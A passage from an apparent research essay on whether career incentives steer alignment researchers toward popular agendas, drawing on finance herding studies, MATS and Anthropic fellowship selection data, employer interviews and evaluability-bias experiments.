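Chevalier and Ellison (1999), in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, tested both conditions. They followed 453 people who each ran a US stock fund alone at the start of 1992, 1993 or 1994, for a total of 1,320 yearly observations. They counted managers as dismissed if they left the fund and then either disappeared from the industry's database or managed less money than before. By this measure, 15.5% of the observations counted as dismissals, though some of these managers probably left by choice.

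Poor returns raised the risk of dismissal more for younger managers. A return ten percentage points below average raised that risk by about 7 points for a manager aged 44, the average age, and by 14 points for one aged 34. Holmström's model of career concerns predicts this difference.

Chevalier and Ellison then compared managers who had similar returns but different portfolios. They measured how far each fund was from the average for its type, both in its mix of industry sectors and in the risk it took that was unrelated to movements of the whole market. The table gives the change in a manager's risk of dismissal, in percentage points, when the fund was one standard deviation further from the average.

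| Manager's age and result | Unusual mix of sectors | Unusual level of risk |
|---|---|---|
| 35, trailed the market | +4.5 | +5.5 |
| 35, beat the market | +2.0 | +1.0 |
| 45, trailed the market | +2.7 | +2.0 |
| 45, beat the market | +0.4 | −2.2 |

Only the increases of 4.5, 5.5 and 2.7 points are statistically significant. The penalty fell mainly on people whose unusual choices went badly, which resembles the risk of failing alone that Ben, the manager, avoided by copying Anna.

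Young managers also chose more conventional portfolios. A manager ten years younger than average had a sector mix about 11% closer to the norm and a risk level about 12% closer. Selection is unlikely to explain this, because if bold young managers lose their jobs more often, the older managers who remain should be more conventional, but they were less so.

The penalty may have little to do with perceived ability, however. Fund companies promise customers a style of investing, and customers may object when a stock fund does something else. Jeff Vinik ran Fidelity's Magellan fund, which beat 80% of growth funds in 1995, but the press criticized his heavy bet on technology stocks. He then moved into cash and bonds, trailed the market by six points and left in 1996. A company could punish a manager for straying from the promised style without thinking him any less talented. The head of an interpretability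 team might similarly turn down a gifted theorist because the team needs interpretability work.

### Analysts and economic forecasters

Stock analysts at brokerages publish earnings forecasts that anyone can compare with the consensus, the average of other analysts' forecasts. In *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose their jobs after forecasts far from the consensus, even when accuracy was the same. In an earlier version of the paper, the same economists found that younger analysts stayed closer to the consensus and tended to publish after their older colleagues. Publishing later makes copying easier, but it also gives an analyst more information.

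Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, likewise found that experienced analysts were more likely to make bold forecasts, as were those with a better record or a larger employer. Analysts who covered many industries were less bold. They, like beginners, may know less about each company, in which case staying near the consensus is sensible whatever their employers think.

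Economic forecasters also seem to grow bolder with age. In *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, Lamont (2002) found that older and more established forecasters made more radical predictions and were less accurate as a result. He used *Business Week*'s annual survey, with a 1971 to 1992 sample of 118 economists and 15 computer models. Forecasts of economic growth moved another 0.22 percentage points from the consensus for each additional ten years of experience, according to The University of Chicago Magazine's *The Numbers Game* (1996). That is a noticeable change when growth is often only 2% or 3%.

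But most of the effect came from 11 people who had founded consulting firms under their own names. Forecasters who stayed with one employer changed little over their careers. Lamont attributed this to owners gaining more from publicity and to people remembering good predictions longer than bad ones. His result is therefore stronger evidence that professionals gain by standing out than that insecure juniors conform.

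Other data also contradicted Lamont's results. Stark (1997), in *Macroeconomic forecasts and microeconomic forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, found this by repeating the test on a survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. Stark thought a difference in the surveys' methods could explain the conflict. One difference is that the Philadelphia survey is anonymous, so a radical forecast brings the forecaster no direct publicity.

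### How to tell copying from shared information

Analysts who read the same company report may independently reach the same forecast, so similar forecasts don't prove that anyone copied. Hirshleifer and Teoh (2008), in *Thought and Behavior Contagion in Capital Markets*, call this clustering and exclude it from their definition of herding. Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, developed a test that allows for shared information by comparing each forecast with both the consensus and the earnings the company later reports.

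Suppose the consensus forecast for a company's earnings is $2.00 a share, and an analyst's own information leads her to expect $2.20. If she publishes $2.20, earnings are equally likely to turn out higher or lower. If she publishes $2.10 to stay near her colleagues, earnings will usually be higher than her forecast, and if she exaggerates and publishes $2.30, they will usually be lower. With a typical error of 20 cents, each would happen about 69% of the time.

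A researcher can therefore find the share of forecasts above the consensus that prove too high and the share of those below it that prove too low, then average the two. Honest forecasters should score about 50%. A lower score indicates herding and a higher one anti-herding. Averaging also allows for unforeseen shocks. A recession might make 70% of the honest forecasts above the consensus too high and only 30% of those below it too low, but the average would still be 50%.

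Bernhardt and colleagues found anti-herding, meaning that analysts' forecasts were further from the consensus than their own information justified. Chen and Jiang, in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, also found that analysts gave their private information too much weight on average, especially when their forecasts were more favorable than the consensus. Overconfidence alone should affect favorable and unfavorable forecasts equally, so some of these analysts may have wanted to please the companies they covered.

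*Biased surveys* reports a similar pattern among economic forecasters, who gave too little weight to the previous consensus, as people would if they wanted to stand out. The Federal Reserve's staff forecasts showed no such bias. The biased forecasts came from the anonymous Philadelphia survey, but many of its respondents also make public forecasts and may use the same numbers in both.

These findings are compatible with those on dismissed analysts, because the average analyst may exaggerate while beginners hold back, and a single score for the whole profession would hide the difference. The test also can't show why people depart from their own information.

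Analysts do seem to herd when they recommend buying or selling a stock. Jegadeesh and Kim (2010), in *Do Analysts Herd?*, found that prices moved more when a new recommendation was further from the consensus. They inferred that investors know about the herding and discount recommendations that follow the crowd. Prices may instead have moved less because recommendations closer to the consensus contain less news. An earnings forecast can be checked against reported earnings a few weeks later, but no single figure proves a recommendation right or wrong. If that difference is why analysts herd in their recommendations and exaggerate in their forecasts, it fits the theory that copying is more attractive when evaluators can't see the outcome. The studies used different tests, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

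In a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Fujiwara reported that professional forecasters seemed to herd on stock prices but to be bold on bond yields. Part of the difference came from habit, meaning the influence of their own past forecasts rather than other people's.

### When a reputation changes

Young and old professionals differ in experience, knowledge and self-confidence as well as reputation, so a sudden change in one person's reputation gives a cleaner test of its effect. Liyue Yan's *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, published online in December 2025, compares stock analysts who won a performance award with runners-up of similar ability. Yan subtracted the runners-up's change in behavior from the winners' change to remove the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally. In an earlier version of the study, *Consequences of Winning*, Yan found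 that analysts herded less after their reputations rose.

An award can also make analysts trust their own judgment more, so they might copy less even if they aren't thinking about their employers. But the theory also predicts how shared sources affect copying, which helps distinguish reputational herding from an information cascade. If all analysts use the same sources, ten matching forecasts are little better as evidence than one, so an analyst who only wants to be right has less reason to copy them, while one who wants to look able has more reason, as Ben did when able managers shared a signal. Yan concludes that the results as a whole are consistent with reputational herding.

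Reputation may also encourage larger risks. Yan traced the careers of about 3,000 analysts on LinkedIn and found that award winners were 30% to 40% more likely than comparable analysts to become entrepreneurs.

A new job seems to have the opposite effect. *Changes to the Work Environment and Analyst Herding Behavior* (2026) reports strong herding after analysts change employers, possibly because the new workplace is unfamiliar. Career concerns could be responsible, since a new boss knows less about them, but analysts may also need other people's forecasts more because they have lost contacts and data. Their accuracy did not change significantly, but the herding can still do harm because each analyst who copies adds less independent information to the consensus that others use.

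In *Tournaments of Financial Analysts*, Yin and Zhang studied analysts who competed for annual rankings and for rewards inside their firms from 1991 to 2007. Analysts who were behind partway through a tournament were more likely than those ahead to make bolder forecasts afterward, and the difference was larger among inexperienced analysts. Career risk therefore seems to make juniors more cautious when they have a position to protect than when they are already losing.

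Being different can also be a real sign of skill. In *Does Herding Behavior Reveal Skill?*, Jiang and Verardo (2018) found that mutual funds that followed the crowd's trades earned over 2% a year less than funds that went against it. The gap was larger among managers with stronger career concerns. An employer in that industry who favored dissenters would often have been right, but checking whether the same is true of alignment researchers would be much harder.

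### What carries over to alignment research

Bernhardt and colleagues' test can't be used on agendas, because no result comparable to a company's reported earnings shows within months whether an agenda was good. The lack of such a result could also affect the penalty for being different. In Chevalier and Ellison's data, that penalty fell mainly on managers who had visibly failed, and an unusual agenda may never fail so clearly. Evaluators might still count a year without publishable work as a failure.

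The small size of the effect in finance is also a reason for caution. Managers ten years younger than average were only about 11% closer to the norm, whereas Arb Research's estimates for popular and neglected alignment agendas differ by a factor of ten or more. These two measures aren't directly comparable, and the total effect among fund managers could be larger, because comparing managers by age misses any herding that is equally common among young and old. But these studies provide no evidence that career risk alone could leave an agenda with almost no researchers.

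Some evidence from finance suggests that beginners prefer work that shows their ability quickly. In the model of *Career Concerns, Short Termism, and Real Options*, new fund managers gain from short-term investments because these reveal skill sooner, and those who turn out to be unskilled can leave. Experienced, skilled managers take the long-term opportunities. Data on US mutual funds were consistent with the model. New alignment researchers could have the same reason to choose work that is easy to judge.

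Some alignment researchers would accept a career penalty for moral reasons, so evidence that employers penalize unusual agendas would not show that researchers conform. A study would have to measure the penalty separately from the response to it, as Chevalier and Ellison did.

The most direct study would follow fellows for several years and compare their later jobs with how unusual their agendas were. It could start with a confidential survey of applicants' beliefs and have several judges rate each fellow's ability on the same coding and research tasks. Researchers could then compare fellows of similar ability whose projects had gone equally well or badly. Applications for jobs outside a fellow's own agenda would be especially informative. A specialist in agent foundations will find few openings in that field even if everyone thinks highly of them, but if they were also less likely to be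 hired for an evaluations job than applicants with the same relevant skills, that would point more clearly to a loss of reputation.

It would be hard to find enough people for such a study. Suppose one in ten of the 446 MATS fellows who had taken part by early 2026 had chosen an unusual agenda. A study of all 446 would have a good chance of detecting a penalty only if the penalty lowered employment by nearly 20 percentage points. The significant penalties Chevalier and Ellison found for fund managers were between 2.7 and 5.5 points.

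A study could also hold ability nearly constant by comparing people just above and just below a cutoff. *Do Professional Rankings Affect Analyst Behavior?* compares analysts who took third place in an industry ranking with those who barely missed it. A similar study in alignment could compare fellows who narrowly won an extension with those who narrowly missed one, and see which group later took on more unusual projects. But an extension brings funding as well as prestige, and only a few dozen fellows would be near the cutoff.

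An experiment with evaluators would need fewer fellows. Researchers could send mentors, hiring managers and grantmakers invented applications that were identical except for the agenda and whether the project had succeeded. If evaluators rated a failure on an unusual agenda below an equally bad failure on a popular one, that would be the penalty that reputational herding requires. Evaluators might be more generous when no real salaries are at stake, so a small difference in ratings could understate the penalty.

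## What fellowships and AI companies select for

There are no public records on alignment researchers like those on fund managers, so the closest evidence comes from interviews with employers and one fellowship's application data. Employers clearly prefer people who can advance existing agendas. It is much harder to tell whether they also consider people who choose unusual agendas less able, because employers could make the same hiring decisions if they were short of supervisors or wanted relevant experience.

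### What employers say they want

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described a shortage of senior researchers able to supervise newcomers. An organization may have the money for ten juniors, but if its senior staff have time for three, hiring more would make the supervision worse. Employers have therefore become very selective and look for people who need little guidance.

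MATS sorts researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly and advance existing agendas, Connectors create new agendas, and Amplifiers help teams grow by managing people and projects. Technical organizations now want Iterators most, but a majority of those interviewed expect Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experiments.

Employers had shown much less interest in Connectors in 2024. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, by yams, Jones and colleagues, drew on 31 interviews from that winter and spring. AI companies had a backlog of experiments and wanted experienced Iterators to work through it. Most small organizations had formed around one founder's idea and needed people to pursue it. Funders of independent researchers wanted more proposals on a few existing directions and fewer "speculative new agendas". Academics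 also wanted Iterators most, though they rated Connectors more highly than the companies did.

Some growing organizations noticed that candidates with a strong research vision tended to be worse at compromise, and they preferred cooperative people over those with strong opinions about AI safety strategy. Such an employer may reject a dissenter it considers brilliant because it doesn't want to manage them.

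Employers can also want Iterators without wanting conventional ideas. An Iterator could test the predictions of an obscure theory, and the 2024 interviewers counted Buck Shlegeris, whose organization made control popular, as a Connector. Most employers would have made an exception for an experienced Connector with a record of good ideas, but they find this talent hard to recognize in newcomers. They can compare two Iterators by their papers, code or speed on a programming test, whereas most interviewees thought that spotting a good Connector took weeks of conversation with several experts. Career concerns would then push newcomers toward work that is easy to judge.

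Yet many newcomers weren't adapting to this demand. yams and colleagues thought the field was attracting too many inexperienced Connectors, judging by how many applied to MATS and similar programs. If most applicants were hiding unusual ideas to look employable, we would expect fewer Connectors among them. These Connectors may not have known what employers wanted, or may have known and applied anyway.

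Both studies report interviewers' impressions, and MATS both chose the organizations and trains people for them to hire. A reader worried that jobs for Connectors might never appear and asked how well the 2024 findings had held up. MATS replied that it hadn't formally checked, but that the three types still seemed sound. It said companies still wanted Iterators, but increasingly ones with excellent judgment about which research to pursue. A fellow who trains as a Connector because of this forecast bears most of the risk that it is wrong.

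### References from people employers know

According to the 2025 interviews, the best way to get hired is to have already worked with the employer or with someone whose judgment the employer trusts. Employers learn more from such shared work than from credentials, interviews or even publications. They give little weight to ordinary academic references because, as one put it, every professor calls their students brilliant.

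A hypothetical example shows how much it can matter who writes a reference. Suppose 20% of applicants are good enough for a post. A trusted colleague recommends 90% of the good applicants and 10% of the others, so an applicant with the colleague's recommendation has a 69% chance of being good. A professor the employer doesn't know recommends every good applicant and 80% of the others, so the professor's recommendation raises the chance to only 24%. If the employer hires only applicants with at least a 60% chance of being good, even the professor's best student won't be hired on a reference alone.

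The employer in this example has no opinion about agendas, but a researcher's agenda affects who can write the reference. Ruth, the newcomer choosing between interpretability and agent foundations, would probably find a mentor known to company managers more easily in interpretability. In agent foundations, her mentor might be respected mainly by other theorists. The managers wouldn't think her less able for choosing agent foundations, but they would remain unsure of her ability. A reference from a theorist they trusted could resolve that doubt, as could a short period of working directly with the managers.

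Fellowships provide some of this evidence, since mentors watch fellows work for months. But some employers told MATS that three months was often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. The distinction is probably harder to make when the work produces few early results. Interviewees have proposed changes to both references and trials.

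### Who gets a place at MATS

The most detailed figures on selection come from MATS (2026), an unsigned set of 31 analyses generated on May 10 to help plan the autumn cohort. The commentary doesn't always match the numbers. According to the commentary, for example, application data can explain at most about 25% of the variation in mentors' ratings, but the figure given for one cohort is 34%. The counts are therefore more useful than the conclusions drawn from them.

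For MATS's summer 2026 program, applicants chose one or more broad tracks. A language model screened them and scored their materials, and the best went on to streams, each run by one mentor or a group, which ranked the people they wanted. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied and at least one stream ranked 189 of them. Of those 189, 126 received offers and the other 63 went on a waiting list.

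The theory track drew 687 applicants, of whom streams ranked 75 and 36 got offers. The empirical track drew 1,683, with 147 ranked and 107 offers. Theory applicants were therefore more likely to impress a mentor (10.9% against 8.7%) but less likely to get a place (5.2% against 6.4%). The difference arose at the last stage:

| Share of the remaining applicants who | Theory | Empirical |
|---|---|---|
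| Passed the first screen | 87% | 95% |
| Then reached the streams | 38% | 40% |
| Then earned a ranking from at least one stream | 33% | 23% |
| Then received an offer | 48% | 73% |

If mentors generally looked down on people interested in theory, they should have ranked fewer of them. But theory mentors presumably did much of this ranking, so the rankings are weak evidence of what interpretability or evaluations mentors think of theorists. A shortage of places seems a better explanation for the drop at the end. Of the 63 people on the waiting list, 39 had chosen theory, although less than a third of all applicants had.

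The gap in offers is small in absolute terms. At the empirical track's rate, theory applicants would have received 44 offers, eight more than they did. Of the 126 successful applicants, 107 had chosen the empirical track and 36 had chosen theory, so at least 17 had chosen both, and some of these may have received a place on an empirical project. At most 19 had chosen theory without the empirical track.

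A preference for conventional work could still cause a shortage of places by limiting who can mentor, before any fellow applies. If companies and funders employ few theorists, few theorists can supervise. The MATS streams for summer 2026 did include some unusual work, such as agent foundations and the Alignment Research Center's theoretical work on neural networks. The agent foundations mentor asked for philosophical and mathematical skill and was flexible about the topic.

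### How much past experience counts

MATS advises applicants to show a track record relevant to their chosen stream, credible references, and visible work such as papers, blog posts or code. For the empirical track, it combined these qualities into a score weighted 50% on research skill, 35% on technical execution and 15% on soft skills. It then multiplied the research skill component by 1 if the applicant had direct experience with the topics of the streams they had applied to, 0.85 if their experience was adjacent, and 0.60 if it was distant.

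Suppose an applicant earns 0.9 for every quality but has only distant experience. Research skill contributes 0.50 × 0.9 × 0.60, or 0.27, and the other qualities contribute 0.45, for a total of 0.72. An applicant with direct experience gets the same total by earning 0.72 for every quality. The applicant from a distant field therefore has to earn 25% more for every quality to tie.

This discount applies to anyone who changes topics, however popular their old one was. An interpretability researcher applying to a distant stream would lose as much credit for past work as a specialist in agent foundations. But more mentors work on the popular agendas, so more of them will give full credit for experience there. If Ruth expects to apply again next year, she has a reason to spend this year on work that many mentors will count as direct experience, even if nobody thinks agent foundations is foolish.

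The discount is also in tension with the call for the winter 2027 cohort, in which MATS said it looks for people whom traditional pipelines might overlook, including technical researchers new to machine learning. These applicants can still get in, because the discount leaves half of the score untouched, but they need higher ratings.

MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* compares the score with mentors' decisions on 480 empirical applicants, 65 of whom mentors ranked. The score would place a randomly chosen ranked applicant above a randomly chosen unranked one 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Changing the discounts for experience improved this figure by less than one percentage point, and the analysis describes the existing discounts as essentially optimal.

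That conclusion is too strong. If changing the discounts hardly affects the predictions, the data can't show which discounts are right. The test also covered only values between 0.4 and 0.7 for distant experience, so it didn't include removing the discount. And all 480 applicants had already passed an earlier stage that used the score, so the data exclude anyone whose distant experience kept them out. Even a perfect match with mentors' decisions wouldn't prove that the decisions were good, because a formula fitted to biased mentors would copy their bias.

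Mentors' later ratings of fellows would be a better check, but they didn't yet exist for the summer 2026 cohort. Three earlier cohorts give some reason to doubt selection in general, because a timed coding test predicted who got in but not how highly mentors later rated them. The test may predict ratings better than this suggests, since few people with low scores were admitted, but MATS still recommends giving it less weight.

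Mentors also seem to differ on what makes a good applicant. Those in interpretability gave a lot of weight to mathematics and research skill, while those in control and oversight favored software engineering and soft skills. Across the empirical streams, the weights that best fit mentors' choices were 23% for mathematics, compared with 7% in the official score, and zero for machine-learning engineering. These estimates are rough because they are based on only 65 ranked applicants, but they count against the simplest herding model's assumption that all evaluators judge people alike.

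### Who decides what fellows work on

Interpretability accounted for 44% of fellows' research in the winter 2023–24 MATS program, compared with 18% for evaluations and demonstrations and 17% for oversight and control. MATS also found that 52% of fellows' presentations featured interpretability. For summer 2024, the organizers planned to reduce interpretability's share of research to 35% and raise that of oversight and control to 27%, based on their own research priorities and the available mentors.

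Under that plan, about a tenth of the fellowship's research would move between agendas without any applicant changing their mind. The 2026 figures don't show whether interpretability has shrunk further. About 85% of those offered a summer place had chosen the empirical track, but that track covers interpretability, evaluations and control.

Fellows do have some choice once they arrive. In a large stream called the megastream, mentors from several organizations recruit together. According to MATS, Anthropic opens the program with a session where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere pitch projects. Fellows try some out for about a week, then state their preferences. They can also pitch their own projects.

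A fellow in this position sees many good projects, most of them from people who might later hire or recommend the fellow. Choosing something else means turning down an experienced supervisor as well as the topic. Other streams offer less freedom. In one cybersecurity project, the mentors assign the direction and fellows decide how to carry it out. One interpretability mentor puts great weight on fast execution, reasoning that steering a project is easier than teaching someone to work quickly. Fellows' topics are therefore poor evidence of what they privately think matters most.

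### From a fellowship to a job at the company

Anthropic's fellowship began as a pilot, with plans to take 10 to 15 people in March 2025. By its autumn 2026 call for applicants, more than 200 people had taken part. Over 35% of fellows from past cohorts went on to work full-time on AI safety at the company, and Anthropic says many more found safety jobs elsewhere.

Anthropic, one of the field's most sought-after employers, wrote in a 2025 job advertisement that this fellowship and similar ones had recently supplied most of its Alignment Science team's new hires and research papers.

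Fellows spend four months on empirical questions that match the company's research priorities, and choose from projects its researchers propose. The areas are fairly broad and include interpretability, scalable oversight, security and the welfare of AI models, but someone who wants to prove theorems about agency would need another route into the company. Fellows also get about $15,000 a month for computing and daily access to potential colleagues, so researchers have good reasons to apply even if they don't care how able they look.

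Some of the fellows who didn't join the company may have wanted a job and not received an offer, while others may have turned one down, so the 35% figure doesn't measure how attractive the jobs are or how strictly the company selects. Hiring rates for each research area would help. If fellows on security projects joined twice as often as equally good fellows on welfare projects, the next cohort would have an obvious reason to choose security, though the difference might only reflect more vacancies there.

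Figures for MATS are less specific. MATS says fellows in its megastream often end up at Anthropic, Redwood or OpenAI, but gives no numbers. In its 2024 survey of alumni from its first four programs, 49% of respondents had jobs or internships in alignment and 29% did alignment research independently. Only 72 people replied, 46% of those eligible, and those with good news were probably more likely to answer. The independent researchers may have had more freedom to pursue unusual agendas, or they may not have found a job.

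Even at the companies, fellowships don't lead equally well to every kind of safety work. Some staff study new methods, while others build those methods into products without making the models worse at coding or following instructions. According to the 2025 interviews, the companies mostly fill these product jobs with engineers they already employ.

### The case for joining and the calls to leave

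The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025) why he was joining Anthropic to help write the document describing how its model Claude should behave. He thought this might be the best way for him to help, though he wasn't sure. Few people had his background for the work, and after years of writing about alignment from a distance, he wanted to see what putting it into practice involved.

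Carlsmith took seriously the main objection to his new job, which was that improving such a document may do little because most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey it. He replied that a system could also cause a catastrophe while obeying the document, and that the boundary between obeying and disobeying might matter too.

He believed that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because it can do useful things that only a leading company can, such as showing what good safety practice looks like. But he didn't think the decision depended on this, because a person can do good inside a harmful organization, and he thought some people he knew were doing so. He also argued that slowing AI down only helps if somebody uses the extra time to learn how to make it safe.

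Carlsmith was less comfortable about adding to the number of safety researchers at one company, Anthropic. He listed groupthink, unhealthy status dynamics and reluctance to criticize Anthropic among the risks, and accepted that he was making them slightly worse. People disagree about how concentrated the field has become. In a forum discussion, one person counted about 55% of people working in safety as being at Anthropic, and another was skeptical. That count must use a much wider definition than the 2025 headcount of technical staff, which found about 600 people, 40 of them at Anthropic.

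Carlsmith hoped to limit the effect of working at Anthropic on his views by staying in touch with people who disagreed with the company, and it had agreed that he could write freely about most subjects. Readers pressed him about equity, since he would lose money if he concluded that a model was too dangerous to sell. He answered that he would accept equity for now, partly to give money away and partly for his security and family. An Anthropic employee responding to the same concern thought equity had a tiny influence compared with colleagues' opinions, a stable high-status job and the pleasure of being an insider. If that employee is right, giving up equity would remove little of the pressure to agree with the company.

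Carlsmith is an unusual case because Anthropic wanted a philosopher for a task that few people had ever done, and he already had a long public record. His experience fits the prediction that people with strong reputations can safely make unusual choices, but it is weak evidence of what would happen to Ruth.

The argument became much more public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the surge of attention that followed. Coxon left two months before any of his equity would have vested, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. But he wasn't an alignment researcher. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad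 AI safety discussion* (2026).

In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Joe Benton wrote that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, and that the public can't see what happens inside them. He was moving to METR, which assesses AI systems independently. He also described former colleagues who felt trapped because they expected less conscientious people to replace them if they left.

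Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, noted that important staff publicly endorsed the warning while remaining at the company. Their openness suggests that criticism had become less risky than Richard Ngo remembered it being at OpenAI, or at least that it was easier once somebody else had spoken first.

The strongest call to leave came in October from Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI. He told people who put safety first to quit the leading companies, because their safety work wasn't slowing a dangerous race enough (Bengio, 2026). He accepted that there were real reasons to stay, including access to information and resources that outsiders lack. He was also recruiting for his nonprofit, LawZero, which aims to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its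 work.

It is too early to know whether company jobs have lost their appeal. MATS closed its winter applications on September 6, three days before Coxon's announcement, so the announcement can't have affected its application numbers. Anthropic's deadline for its January fellowship cohort was October 18, ten days after Bengio's letter. A fall in applications from people with safety experience would be a first sign, although the publicity could also have brought in many new applicants. The choices of people with offers from both a company and a nonprofit would be more informative.

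The pay gap probably hasn't closed. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at around $550,000 a year, far more than most nonprofits pay. LawZero's new funding gives people who want to leave another place to work, but people who change employers don't necessarily change agendas. Benton went to an organization best known for evaluations, already one of the field's largest areas.

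### What would show a penalty for unusual agendas

Testing whether mentors penalize applicants for their agenda requires separating that agenda from relevant experience. Suppose a control mentor receives equally rated applications from a specialist in agent foundations and a particle physicist. Neither has worked on anything close to control, so they would get the same discount and the same score. If mentors repeatedly ranked the physicist higher, lack of relevant experience couldn't explain it.

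The mentors might still have a reason unrelated to ability, such as expecting the theorist to lose interest in control and return to agent foundations. Asking them to rate ability and likely commitment separately could rule this out, but mentors seem to find such distinctions difficult. In the MATS data, a single overall impression accounts for 60% to 70% of the variation in their ratings of fellows on four qualities. Independent ratings of ability would also help, especially if the judges didn't know the applicant's agenda.

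Another sign would be fellows with unusual agendas doing better than expected. If mentors accept people on popular agendas when they seem 60% likely to do well, but demand 75% from people on unusual ones, the least promising fellows with unusual agendas should outperform the least promising fellows with popular ones. Comparing the two groups' averages could mislead, because one group might contain more exceptional fellows. It would be more useful to compare fellows who only just got a place, but with about 120 fellows in a cohort, finding enough of them would take several years.

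MATS could learn sooner why theory applicants are left on the waiting list by funding ten more places for theory. If mentors filled those places from the list and the new fellows earned ratings as good as everyone else's, the problem would have been a lack of places. The test wouldn't explain why there were so few, which depends on the people who decide which senior researchers to hire and fund.

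## Whether measurable output wins grants and recognition

When choosing senior researchers, employers and grantmakers may prefer work they can measure, such as papers, benchmark scores and working code. That might be sensible, because a grantmaker who can't tell good theory from bad will waste some money on bad theory. It might also be a mistake caused by evaluability bias, the tendency to overrate whatever is easy to assess.

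### Dictionaries, programmers and charities

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students what they would pay for secondhand music dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries that looked new and one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw only one dictionary offered more if it was the one that looked new, while students who saw both offered more for the larger one. Everyone knows that a torn cover is bad, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary without another to compare it with.

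In another experiment, students set a salary for a programmer who would work in an unfamiliar computer language. One candidate had excellent grades and had written 10 programs in the language, and the other had mediocre grades and had written 70. The students knew what good grades looked like but had little idea how much experience 10 or 70 programs represented. They again reversed their preference when they could compare the two candidates.

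*The evaluability bias in charitable giving* (Caviola, Faulmüller and colleagues, 2014) named evaluability bias. It defined the bias as weighting a feature in proportion to how easy it is to evaluate, rather than by criteria people consider more relevant after reflection. The researchers asked 94 Americans how much they would hypothetically donate to charities that differed in administrative costs and lives saved. The table shows the average amounts from all three experiments, with salaries as reported in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999).

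| Option | Seen alone | Seen side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary: 10,000 entries, like new | $24 | $19 |
| Dictionary: 20,000 entries, torn cover | $20 | $27 |
| Programmer: excellent grades, 10 programs | $32,700 | $31,200 |
| Programmer: mediocre grades, 70 programs | $26,800 | $33,200 |
| Charity: lower administrative costs, less than half as many lives saved | $254 | $102 |
| Charity: 60% spent on administration, five lives saved per $1,000 | $156 | $310 |

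The $4 gap between the dictionaries when each was seen alone could be due to chance, but the overall reversal is very unlikely to be. Spiteri (2022), in *Does the evaluability bias hold when giving to animal charities?*, repeated the charity experiment and again found that people chose by lives saved when they could compare charities.

These people may have been less irrational than they look. A student who does not know the usual size of a music dictionary has little reason to pay extra for 20,000 entries. In a further experiment with CD players, Hsee told some students the best and worst distortion ratings on the market, and their preferences no longer reversed because they could now judge the ratings. Likewise, a specialist in agent foundations may find a new definition of agency easy to judge when a generalist grantmaker does not.

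Comparing proposals side by side would help that grantmaker less than it helped the students. Anyone can see that 20,000 is more than 10,000, but two theories of agency have no such numbers to compare. A grantmaker who can't follow either theory will learn little from reading both, and may judge the applicants by their publication lists instead.

Researchers could have the same bias when they choose their own work. Hsee and colleagues remark that academics usually consider projects one at a time instead of collecting several and choosing among them. An alignment researcher who starts an experiment soon after thinking of it may never compare it with a harder project that matters more. That would narrow the field toward work that is easy to judge, even if nobody cared about grants or reputation.

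### Paying for papers

Evaluators who reward papers can distort research even if they know that papers aren't everything. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can check whether the builder finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. A bonus for punctuality would draw the builder's effort away from the unmeasured work. If that work is essential, the efficient contract pays only a fixed fee, even when the builder doesn't mind risk. The same reasoning supports critics who say that teachers paid for test results would neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking.

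Suppose a researcher divides a 40-hour week between writing papers and conceptual work, and each activity's value to the field is the square root of the hours spent on it. The best split is 20 hours each, for a total value of 8.9. The researcher cares about the field and would choose this split without any outside incentive. Then a grantmaker starts judging renewals by papers, which makes papers three times as valuable to the researcher. The researcher now spends 36 hours on papers and 4 on conceptual work, and the total value to the field falls to 8.0.

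The reward might also make the researcher work harder. But the researcher would have to work 50 hours a week, 45 of them on papers, to bring the total back to 8.9.

The damage from rewarding measurable output depends on how the measured and unmeasured tasks affect each other. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, rewarding the measured task becomes more attractive if doing it makes the unmeasured task easier. An interpretability researcher who has to publish experiments may think more clearly about what a feature is, so rewarding papers could encourage both the experiments and the conceptual work. A researcher who needs three years of thought before having anything to publish would gain much less.

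Grantmakers in alignment don't usually pay by the paper, but the prospect of a renewal can give researchers the same incentive to publish. A fixed stipend wouldn't remove that incentive. If Ruth, the newcomer choosing between interpretability and agent foundations, had three years of guaranteed funding from a grantmaker who never counted papers, she would still expect her next employer to count them.

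### How reviewers treat novel proposals

The best evidence on reviewers comes from medicine and other established sciences. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a grant competition at a leading research university and randomly assigned reviewers to proposals, producing 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. The random assignment rules out the explanation that the harshest reviewers simply received the most novel work.

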